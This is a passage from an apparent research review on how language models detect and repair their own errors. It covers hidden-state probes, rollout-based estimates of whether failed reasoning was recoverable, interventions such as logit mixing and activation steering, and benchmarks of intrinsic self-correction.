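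As another, more direct control for the model's knowledge, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. When they combined this share with the overt signals, adding the probe still raised the AUROC for predicting whether the second answer would be right, from 0.915 to 0.934.

This result is convincing for the questions as a whole, but it almost certainly does not apply to the 856 changed errors. The test statistic for the improvement was 99.0, but adding the probe to the overt signals for those 856 answers gave only 9.5. Across all questions, most second answers are right because the first one was right and Gemma kept it. It is therefore still unknown whether the probe predicts successful repairs better than the 20 samples do, although the researchers have the data to check.

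They also found that the direction their probe uses to predict the verdict is almost exactly at right angles to the direction that predicts how many of the 20 samples are right. They take this to mean that error detection is independent of the model's knowledge. But the two probes can give correlated scores, because the numbers in a hidden state are correlated. The comparison also uses the probe that detects errors, not the one that predicts repairs.

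The existing experiment has only one first answer and one revision per question, so every comparison between a success and a failure also compares two different questions. A stronger test would keep the question fixed and vary the answer, as Kirin did when he compared right and wrong answers to the same logic question. Researchers could sample several wrong answers to each question, let the model revise each one, and check whether the signal at the line break predicts which revisions succeed.

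The signal also does not carry over between tasks. Probes trained on one task to predict which changed errors would become right were close to chance on the other, with an AUROC of 0.547 from trivia to sentence pairs and 0.477 from sentence pairs to trivia. Probes trained to predict verdicts reached 0.934 from sentence pairs to trivia, but only 0.587 from trivia to sentence pairs.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to repairs drawing on different knowledge in different tasks. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the trivia probe detected familiar subjects and the other probe detected contradictions between sentences. Either way, there is no evidence yet of a general signal that an error is correctable. A developer would need to collect successful and failed revisions for each kind of task before training a probe.

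### Interventions on error detection

The study's strongest evidence concerns how Gemma detects errors. As in their study of stated confidence, the researchers used activation patching and made the answer unreadable to the model. They measured how well Gemma could tell right answers from wrong ones with *d′*, which is zero when a model endorses both equally often and higher when it separates them better. Making the answer unreadable lowered *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's original hidden state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

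Erasing only the line break's hidden state had no effect, because the last token of the answer seems to carry the same information. At layer 27, erasing only the answer's last token left *d′* at 0.82, and erasing both reduced it to 0.31. Gemma can therefore use the information at the line break to detect errors, but does not depend on it.

None of these experiments measured second answers, so it remains unclear whether Gemma uses any information about correctability when it revises, or whether only a probe can read it. The model may not use information that a probe can read. In the same experiments, probes could also predict the verdict from tokens shortly after the line break, but restoring the hidden states there did not improve error detection.

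Researchers could test correctability in the same way by taking the hidden state at the line break from an error that the model later fixed, inserting it into one that it failed to fix, and checking whether the second answer changes. They would have to measure both how often the model revises and how often its revisions are correct, because an intervention might make it more likely to revise without making its revisions any better.

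Good error detection does not guarantee successful repair. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe flagged likely errors in step-by-step solutions and the model then revised them, but accuracy fell by 3%. Even with perfect error flags, accuracy rose by only 1%.

### Related experiments

No independent group seems to have repeated the main experiment, but later studies bear on its interpretation.

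In Kumaran's follow-up on abstention, the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B just after an answer predicted whether the model would stand by that answer far better than whether the answer was right. They predicted correctness only about as well as the model's overt confidence signals combined. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 27B. The questions were multiple choice and the model had no second attempt, so the study does not contradict the result on repairs. But it makes it less plausible that the state after an answer contains a rich assessment of what the model knows.

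Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's opinion of its answer by studying cases where the two conflict, such as when a model endorses 197 as the product of 14 and 14 or rejects a right answer. Lu trained probes on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using only labels for whether answers were right, then tested the probes on a different subject. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected (AUROC 0.57–0.87 for this reversed order). Lu selected cases in which the model's judgment was confident, so the results do not show how often such probes fail in ordinary use.

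This problem is less serious for predicting repairs. Among Gemma's 856 changed errors, the strength of its verdict hardly predicted success, so a probe that detected only the verdict would have done little better than chance. Lu's results are a stronger reason for caution about the word "knowledge", because a probe trained on truth labels may still detect the model's opinion instead.

Xia and colleagues came closest to testing the idea behind the main experiment. Kumaran and colleagues compare the signal at the line break to recognition, since people often recognise an answer they cannot recall. Xia and colleagues measured this gap directly by asking models to pick a word from four options after they had failed to name it in 21 attempts. Among failures with a clear result, models recognised 11 English words for every one they did not, and about 5 Chinese words for every one they did not.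 Recognition is an imperfect measure, because a model may work out which option fits the definition.

Xia and colleagues therefore also gave the models a hint, which corrected many errors that a plain retry did not. When Qwen2.5 72B had to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, it answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word begins with *u*, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. Given the correct first letter, the six models produced 62% of the English words they had failed to name, compared with 11% when they tried again without a hint.

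None of the signals that Xia and colleagues tested consistently separated the words a model failed to name but would recognise from those it would not recognise, apart from a partial exception in English. Probes on hidden states, the variation among sampled answers and the model's own assessment of its answer all helped to separate failed from successful naming, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.84. Recognition matters for repair because hints helped the model name the words it recognised more often than the others.

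The study has too few unrecognised English words (18 to 41 per model) to rule out a modest signal. Its probes also read hidden states before the model answered, whereas Kumaran and colleagues read them afterwards. But even for predicting which words a model would fail to name, averaging the other five models' failures worked better than any probe.

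## Which failed chains of reasoning could still have been saved

In the trivia experiments, the model gave a short answer and had one chance to replace it. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens can go wrong at many points, and someone could restart it from any of them. Starting over discards useful work if the model began well and slipped late, but not if the problem was too hard from the start. Both cases end in a wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which one occurred.

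Subhnil and colleagues use rollouts to test whether a failed chain of reasoning could still have been saved. They have the same model continue repeatedly from a given point in the chain to see whether it was still recoverable there. The remedy is therefore a new continuation by the same model, and a fresh attempt is the special case of continuing from the problem alone. They used rollouts to define three types of failure, then checked whether the type can be identified from hidden states without rollouts.

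### Three ways for an attempt to fail

They divide each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. The continuation value after step *t*, written $V_t$, is the probability that a new continuation from that point ends with the right answer. They estimate it by the share of rollouts that succeed, with 8 rollouts at most of the points they test and 16 at the rest. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

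$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}$$

This number can't rise as the trace goes on. The trace counts as lost from the first step where the number is 0.1 or lower. With that threshold, one lucky success in 16 rollouts (0.0625) isn't enough to make a point recoverable.

The table follows an invented attempt at a geometry problem.

| Step | What the model does | Continuation value | Best reachable value |
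|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has only read the problem | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Chooses a workable method | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Drifts into a pointless calculation | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Returns to the method | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Drops a minus sign | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Builds on the error and settles on an answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only step 4, where the model drops a minus sign, ruins this attempt. Step 2 also looks fatal from its continuation value alone, but the model recovers from it, so the best reachable value stays at 0.60 until step 4.

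Suppose that 20% of rollouts from the end of step 5 still succeeded, because the model sometimes rechecks its signs before it answers. The best reachable value would then be 0.20 at steps 4 and 5 and would never fall to the threshold. The attempt would count as still recoverable at the end, even though its answer was wrong. Subhnil and colleagues call this a near miss. If no continuation value in the table had been above 0.1, the problem would count as a capability gap, meaning that it is beyond the model's ability.

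In real data, taking later steps into account makes a large difference to which step a method picks as the cause of a failure. An earlier method picks the first step with the lowest estimated continuation value. With only a few rollouts per point, estimates of zero are common, and the model often recovers after one. The method that accounts for later steps picked the same step as the earlier method in only 15% of the one-step failures of the smaller model that Subhnil and colleagues tested, and in 12.5% of the larger model's.

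The labels can be misleading. The best reachable value at step 0 is different from the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, which is only 0.30 in the table. An attempt that started at 0.05, found a good idea by chance and then lost it would also count as ruined by one step, although nearly every fresh attempt would fail. "Beyond the model's ability" may also be too strong a label, because each rollout stopped after 4,096 tokens, whereas the original attempts could run to about 16,000. A continuation from an early step may have run out of tokens, and a full-length attempt might solve some of these problems.

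### What a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues collected 144,000 attempts by each of two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, at solving about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. About 20% of the smaller model's attempts were wrong, and 17% of the larger one's. They trained a standard probe on all these attempts to predict whether the final answer is right. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

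The probe misses a wrong answer if, at the last step, it gives that answer at least a 0.5 probability of being right.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong attempts, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model's ability | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable at the end | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are compatible with good calibration. More than 80% of all attempts are right, so a calibrated probe will give many wrong ones a probability above 0.5 of being right. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The difference between the types of failed attempt is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the cutoff in the same way. At 8B, when an attempt ruined by one step was paired at random with a near miss, the probe scored the ruined attempt higher 76%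 of the time.

Perhaps an attempt that has gone wrong beyond repair looks settled from the inside, much as false recall looks like true recall, while a near miss still shows signs of doubt. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they ruled out some simpler ones. After they controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start, the gap in miss rates at 8B was still 12.5 percentage points. At 4B it was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for reporting an effect.

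The wrong attempts that the probe flags therefore include more near misses than a random selection of errors would, but too few to make a retry the obvious response. At these rates, about a fifth of the flagged wrong 8B attempts are still recoverable at the end, and almost half are beyond the model's ability.

A second probe, trained on the same hidden states, reversed the order. For wrong attempts, its training target was the share of successful rollouts at each point instead of a plain "wrong". At 8B, it gave the attempt ruined by one step a higher score than the near miss only 40% of the time. The different target probably explains most of the reversal, since near misses by definition have a higher rollout success rate at the end. But the two probes also differed in training schedule, in how heavily training weighted each step, and in whether they could use later steps to score an earlier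 one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the target. It does show that the first probe's ordering depends partly on how researchers train the probe.

A third probe, trained only on recoverable attempts, learned to predict rollout success rates. Its last prediction for each attempt separated near misses from attempts ruined by one step with an AUROC of 0.91 at both sizes. Subhnil and colleagues play this down because the training target separates the two types. Still, the test problems were new to the probe, so hidden states at the end of a failed attempt seem to indicate whether resampling the ending would help. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads the last paragraph of the attempt, which might do as well if near misses tend to end in visible hesitation.

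A system that has to choose between trying again and giving up would find it more useful to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from attempts that one step ruined, but the evidence that classifiers can do this is weaker. The best classifier used the output of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as many features, with only a few active at once. Given one finished wrong attempt per problem, it distinguished the two types with an AUROC of 0.72 at 8B and 0.67 at 4B. The best baselines that used no internal signals, only information such as the question's wording and the token probabilities, reached 0.67 and 0.62. The same classifier applied directly to hidden states did worse than those baselines, at 0.65 and 0.58.

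### Locating the fatal step

If a probe could identify the step that ruined an attempt, a system could cut the trace just before that step and continue from there. These fatal steps tend to come late, with the median 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. This allows a very simple alternative to the probe, called the length rule. It always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length, regardless of what the model wrote.

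Subhnil and colleagues counted a result as correct if the step a method picked out was within two steps of the fatal one. This margin is generous, since the five steps it allows cover at least 2,000 tokens.

| Probe | Failed attempts in the test | Hits by the probe | Hits by the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to point to the fatal step, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| The same design, tested on a separate set of labels, 4B | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
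| Trained on rollout success rates, 8B | about 2,900 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The first probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs, and the others did not beat it in any of five. Averaging five of the pointing probes gave a hint of useful information. The average beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero, and by 1.7 points under another, with an interval that included zero. At 8B, the correctness probe's predicted chance of success was half a percentage point lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions, a difference far too small to locate the fatal step.

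A search by rollouts checks the success rate at every second step, then narrows down the interval where the trace was lost. At 4B it came within two steps of the fatal one in 80.4% of cases, much better than the probes. But the search read the same stored success rates that the researchers had used to define the fatal step, so the figure measures how well a shortened search reproduces a longer one, not how much better rollouts are than probes.

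The search is also an odd way to repair a failed attempt. It needs success rates at an average of 6.6 points per trace, which takes roughly 26 to 53 continuations at the four to eight rollouts per point used in that test. It can locate the fatal step only if some rollout started before that step succeeds, so by the time it finds the error, it has already produced the right answer. It also has to recognise that answer, which is easy in an experiment with an answer key but hard for most questions people ask. Rollouts of this kind are probably more useful for producing training data than for rescuing an attempt in progress.

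The failed probes don't settle whether hidden states contain the location of the fatal step, for two reasons. The first is that the labels are noisy. Of 815 one-step failures that appeared in both rollout collections, 84 got a different failure type in the second, mostly "beyond the model's ability". If the type changes that often, the exact step must be less certain still, and even a perfect probe would score well below 100%. Subhnil and colleagues think label noise is the main reason for the negative result.

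The second problem is that the software read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, so for about half the traces the vector meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one. The researchers found the error but did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. All the results also come from one model family and one kind of problem.

A monitor that runs while the model is still writing is also limited in principle. Whether an error in step 4 is fatal depends on what the model does in steps 5 and 6. If the model corrects such errors only some of the time, the monitor can at best estimate the odds of a correction from the text so far. This limit doesn't apply to the pointing probes, which read the finished trace.

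### Repairing an attempt or starting afresh

Even knowing exactly where the error is would help only if the reasoning before it were worth keeping. In the invented example it is, because continuing from step 3 succeeds 60% of the time, while a fresh attempt succeeds only 30%.

In about two thirds of the real traces ruined by one step, the best reachable value at the start was above 0.25, so the model had a fair chance at some point, possibly at the beginning. The value was usually low just before the fatal step, although in some attempts it stayed above 0.25 until then. The fatal step therefore often seems to come when an attempt is already failing, and going back one step would gain little. It would be better to restart where the continuation value was highest, but finding that point also takes rollouts, and the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to be too optimistic.

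*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate of how often a failed solution contains anything worth keeping. Hegde used a computer algebra system to check every equation in 1,068 failed solutions by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved only 27.8% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test set. Only 32.9% of the failed solutions contained a false equation, and in 51.6% of those the first equation was already false. That leaves about 16% of the failed solutions (0.329 × 0.484) with a correct beginning followed by a false equation, which Hegde treats as the largest share that a repair could build on.

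In most of the other failures, the model followed a wrong plan or misread the question. In one test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82. Its arithmetic was correct, but the answer should be $18.

Here the first step is already wrong, so there is nothing to save. But a wrong plan can also start with a useful step. If the model had first subtracted the three eggs and then multiplied where it should have subtracted again, the trace would contain no false equation, and Hegde's count would leave it out. The 16% is therefore not a firm upper limit even for this model, and Hegde warns that it may not carry over to others. For the two Qwen3 models, close to 40% of failures had a recoverable stretch before the fatal step. This doesn't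 contradict the 16%, because those models are much stronger, their traces are much longer, and "recoverable" is a different test from "no false equation yet".

Hegde also compared two kinds of retry on the 1,068 failures. An ordinary retry solved 15.1% of them, while a retry with worked examples chosen to match a diagnosis of the first error solved 18.5%. The difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.010), but it is small, and the diagnosis was nearly always right on these training problems. On the test problems, where a classifier identified the type of error correctly 59% of the time, retrying with examples chosen this way fixed only 58 of 473 wrong answers (12.3%).

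Better detection would not have changed much. Hegde estimates that a perfect error detector, with the same number of retries and the same repair rate, would have added 66 correct answers on the 1,319 test questions. For a weak model that mostly makes planning mistakes, "repair" amounts to another attempt at a problem that has already proved hard for it.

### Remedies that change the model's preferences

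A fresh attempt and a restart from the middle both sample again from the same model. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, also tried remedies that change the probabilities themselves. They worked with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that they had trained further on reasoning, and gave them school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and questions about what a piece of code does. For problems that a model had failed at least once, they compared a plain retry with four interventions:

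- raising the temperature, which makes word choices more random, at one suspicious point in the trace
- mixing in the preferences of the model's earlier version, from before the extra training, at that suspicious point
- the same mixing at a random point
- the same mixing at every token

The mixing works on the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. If $z_S$ is the score from the trained model and $z_A$ the score from the earlier version, the mixed score is

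$$z = 0.7\,z_S + 0.3\,z_A$$

Suppose the trained model scores a wrong token 1 point above the right one, while the earlier version scores the right token 3 points above the wrong one. Weighting the two models' scores by 0.7 and 0.3 makes the wrong token's lead 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which puts the right token ahead. Changing the temperature can't reorder the tokens, because it only widens or narrows the gaps between their scores.

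A retry may still rescue an attempt in which the model firmly ranks a wrong token first, because sampling can draw the second-ranked token. Islah and colleagues conclude that it can't, but their own data are evidence against this. For two combinations of model and task, the share of problems solved rose from about 65% after 10 attempts to 77% after 64. This was 6 to 13 percentage points more than three attempts with selected interventions had solved, though it took much more compute. Most of the successful mixing also happened at points where the two versions of the model agreed on the top token, so a change in the token ranking at those points can't fully explain why mixing worked.

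A retry was enough for 43% of the 1,423 failed problems. For another 37%, a retry failed at least half the time and some other intervention had a success rate at least five percentage points higher. Nothing worked for the remaining 20%. These shares depend heavily on the setting. The 20% is much lower than the 53–56% of failures that Subhnil and colleagues place beyond their models' ability, partly because they counted attempts at difficult problems and applied a different threshold. With more retries, some of the 37% would presumably move into the 43%.

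### Choosing a remedy from token probabilities

Knowing that 37% of failures respond better to something other than a retry is useful only if a system can tell which ones, and which remedy to use. Islah and colleagues tried to read this from the token probabilities of the failed attempts, ignoring what the text says. They compute three features, each averaged over a problem's failed attempts:

- **Spread** is the share of tokens at which the trained model favours its own choice unusually strongly, compared with the earlier version.
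- **Concentration** is the size of the strongest such disagreement relative to the average one.
- **Headroom** is how far the probabilities at the point of strongest disagreement would shift if the temperature changed.

The rule chooses a fix based on which feature is highest compared with other failed problems. High spread suggests that the extra training has distorted the whole trace, so the rule mixes in the earlier version of the model at every token. High concentration suggests one bad turn, so it mixes at that point only. If headroom stands out, the rule raises the temperature there, and if nothing stands out, it mixes at a random point. The rule needs no training and no correct answer, only the knowledge that the attempts failed.

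The table gives the average success rate of one further attempt.

| How to choose the next attempt | The 37% group | All failed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 16.3% | 37.2% |
| Pick one of three interventions at random | 26.6% | |
| Always mix at every token | 28.5% | about 35% |
| Use the three features | 28.5% | 37.3% |
| Best remedy for each problem, known in hindsight | 46.8% | 51.4% |

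In the 37% group, the three features raise the success rate by 12.2 percentage points over a retry. Most of that gain comes from how the group was selected. It contains only problems on which a retry did badly and something else did better, so almost any switch away from retrying looks good. A random choice gains 10.2 points, which leaves about 2 points for the features (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6).

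The gain disappears when all failed problems are counted. Because the rule never chooses a plain retry, it loses 7.2 points on the other 63% of problems, which almost exactly cancels the improvement on the 37%. Keeping the gain would require identifying the 37% in advance, and none of the simple scores that Islah and colleagues tried did this well enough to help. Always mixing at every token does as well as the rule on the 37% but does more damage on the other problems.

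The last row of the table shows the gain from a perfect choice of remedy for each problem, but it is exaggerated because choosing in hindsight favors remedies that happened to be lucky. Islah and colleagues tested whether the features could predict the best remedy for the 507 problems that had a clear one. None of their predictors beat a baseline that was right 50.5% of the time, and a model that combined 14 further measurements, including how consistent the failed attempts were with one another, was right 48.5% of the time. The only remedy the features predicted reasonably well was mixing at every token (AUROC 0.79), which was seldom the best. Islah and colleagues conclude that measurements like these can't identify the best remedy for a single problem from its failed traces.

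The features do separate groups of problems by how often a retry succeeds. When the researchers sorted failures into four clusters by the three features, a single retry solved 48.3% of the problems in one cluster and 21.6% in another. But the clusters also differ in content. About 80% of the cluster with the lower success rate came from the two smallest models on graduate-level science questions, whereas nearly half of the other came from school mathematics and code. The features may therefore have done little more than identify the harder test, as many correctness probes do, rather than predict which failures were correctable.

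### Hidden states that rescue a direct answer

A failed trace may also contain the right answer in a form that the model never writes down. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for it with activation patching, the technique that Kumaran and colleagues had used to trace a model's confidence. The procedure is as follows:

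1. Let the model reason step by step about a question, and save its hidden states at every token.
2. Ask the same question again, but demand the answer alone.
3. Just before the model answers, replace the hidden state of the last prompt token with one of the saved states.
4. If the answer is now right, count the saved state as rescuing. Otherwise count it as failed.

They did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 25 sets of questions, from arithmetic to film recommendations. On average, 17% of Llama's saved states and 28% of Qwen's rescued the answer. Some traces that ended in a wrong answer also contained states that rescued it, as they had already found for school mathematics in an earlier study with Amit Parekh.

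A linear probe could distinguish rescuing states from failed ones on new questions. Its AUROC over the 25 tasks averaged 0.84 for Llama (range 0.71–0.92) and 0.80 for Qwen (range 0.52–0.93). The signal carried over to other tasks much better than the repair signal in the Gemma experiment did. For each model, a probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs. The average AUROC was still modest, at 0.71 for Llama when the two tasks required the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't.

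These scores aren't directly comparable to those for predicting a successful revision. The probe scores individual tokens from both successful and failed traces. Patching in a token from near the end of a successful trace may correct the direct answer only because the model has just computed the result, so a probe could score well by recognising such tokens or easy questions. On yes-or-no questions, a patch can also succeed just by tipping the model towards the other answer. A test that used only failed traces and compared tokens within the same trace would come closer to testing whether a failed attempt was worth saving.

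Mehrafarin and Konstas then used the rescuing states to change the model's answers. For each question, they averaged the rescuing states and subtracted half the average of the failed states to get a direction in the space of hidden states. Before the model gave its direct answer, they turned the last hidden state of the prompt to point in that direction.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
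| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer after turning the hidden state | 85% | 86% |
| The same, with one average direction per task | 46% | 50% |

On one arithmetic problem, the model incorrectly answered −40 directly and 80 after reasoning. Once the procedure had turned its hidden state, the model wrote four short lines and gave the correct answer, 48. Of the questions that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning, the procedure fixed 64% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, and the model needed only 19 tokens per question on average.

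These figures overstate what the models could do unaided. To build the direction, the researchers tested each saved state and used the answer key to separate those that worked from those that didn't, so the direction already contains information about which answer is right. The last row of the table shows the results without that help for each question. A single direction averaged over a whole task brought no improvement, even on the questions included in the average. The researchers also trained a predictor to work out the direction from the question alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of a direct answer. For most questions, then, changing a single hidden state is enough to get the right answer from the model, but the researchers have found no way to choose that change without already knowing the answer.

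## How well models correct themselves without outside feedback

A model in use usually has no answer key, and often has no search engine, test program or person to consult. It can still review its own answer and revise it without any new outside information, which is called intrinsic self-correction.

### Early results and unfair tests

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review their own answers to school mathematics and general knowledge questions, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. Several earlier papers had reported successes. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, traced much of this conflict to the way researchers had designed the successful experiments:

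- Some used the answer key during revision. In one case the model never revised an answer that was already right, so it could not spoil any.
- Some gave the first attempt a poor prompt. The method Self-Refine included examples with wrong labels for the first answer, but proper examples for the revision.
- Some gave only the revision a search engine or extra training, although the first attempt could have used them too.
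- Many compared the revised answer only with the first one. Revision takes several calls to the model, so a fairer rival is a majority vote over several samples.

Experiments that use the answer key to skip right answers can hide how often models spoil them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, five models without a reasoning phase reviewed their answers, improving 233 and spoiling 342. An experiment that skipped right answers would have shown only the 233 improvements.

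After setting such designs aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they could not produce that feedback themselves.

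### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct itself, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K word problems. For each wrong solution, the model judged whether it was correct, named the first wrong step, and tried to reach the right answer.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
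|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Repaired when asked to check | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Repaired with the model's own guess at the location | 27% | 15% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it recognised, presumably because a model asked to check its steps solves the problem again, whether or not it judges its first solution wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter. However, Li asked the models to judge only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100% on recognition. Such a model would do harm when its first answer was right. When reviews in *MatSciBench* turned right answers into wrong ones, the main cause (69.6% of cases) was that the model reported a problem that did not exist.

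In a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, models could not reliably find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, but could correct it once they were told where it was. Newer models still have difficulty finding the faulty step. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 4B identified it in 52% of the flawed solutions from the 2024 study's benchmark.

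The last row of the table is consistent with this. Tyen and colleagues gave models the true location of the error, whereas Li gave each model its own guess, which may have pointed to a correct step. Li writes that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek made 8 repairs out of 30 with them, up from 5 without.

Models can also fail to fix errors even when told which answers are wrong. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions like the one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Only 59 of 256 questions met the rules, which included not copying published ones. The researchers told each model which questions had failed, had it explain why, and let it try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the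 failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. Some repeats would happen by chance if one fault is much more common than the others. Models with a reasoning mode had no advantage.

A model may recognise a bad line of thought when asked about it, yet follow it when it appears in its own reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired questions with reasoning about a different question, such as a polynomial problem with thoughts about photosynthesis. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters usually recognised the mismatch. But when the researchers inserted the same text at the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy fell sharply because the models tended to continue with the wrong topic. Short irrelevant passages disrupted the larger models more than the smaller ones.

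### The same error in the user's text

When a model doesn't correct an error, it may be unable to, or it may not be trying. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In one example, the question was about 1 + 1 and the planted error was "The answer is 3." When the error was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there. When it was in the user's message, the same model objected and gave the right answer.

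Let $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ be the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer in the two conditions. The blind spot is then

$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

The blind spot is the gap between how often a model corrects errors in the user's text and how often it corrects errors in its own, as a percentage of the first rate. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. On the hardest problems, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 38.2% of the errors in the user's text and 8.0% of those in its own, which is a gap of 30 percentage points and a blind spot of 79%.

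Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply. The table gives the average share of right final answers.

| Planted errors | Own reply | Own reply plus "Wait" | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School word problems | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It suggests that something may be wrong, but not where the error is or what the right answer would be. The models must have already been able to find and fix many of these errors, and needed only a cue to do so. Every planted statement was wrong, so these scores do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

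Tsui attributes the missing trigger to training data. In common collections of example conversations, the median example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hmm" that signal a correction. In two collections of reasoning traces, the median examples contain 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school word problems, the model corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9% before the training. Its score on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the reduction in the blind spot.

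The hidden states also differ depending on the position of the error. Tsui averaged this difference and used it to steer Llama towards its state when the error comes from the user. This raised its correction rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random vector of the same size. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

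Part of the blind spot may come from the form of the test. A model that has just written an answer can reasonably end its reply, but it has to respond to a user's message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reduced this difference by giving the model the same instruction to audit its reasoning in every condition. The wrong claim always appeared in the model's own thoughts, and some conditions added an exact copy as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In ten of 12 settings, the most effective of these labels had a clear effect, and models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Adding a second copy inside the model's own thoughts barely helped, so the increase does not come just from drawing attention to the claim.

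The final answers, however, hardly changed. Many models had already recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the wrong claim. With only 30 tasks per setting, Chen and colleagues could have missed a moderate improvement, but their main effect concerns whether a model names an error, not whether it gets the answer right.

A larger doubt is whether planted errors resemble real ones. A model may correct a planted error because it already knew the answer, as with the trivia answers planted for Gemma. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases, and some of these successes may come from having another attempt rather than from the move. For such models, correcting most real errors seems to take more than a trigger.

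*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) provides a little evidence from a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session that contained only the finished text found 27.1% of the errors, while a single review in the session with the full history found 28.3%. The fresh session should have done clearly better if the blind spot were the main obstacle. However, the study is small, and Song had to exclude one run whose records could not be confirmed as the model's output, so fresh sessions may still have an advantage.

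### What reasoning training has changed

The methods that worked in the 2024 survey often trained models on more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Reasoning models instead learn to correct themselves mostly through rewards for right final answers. A trace that goes wrong and then recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout.

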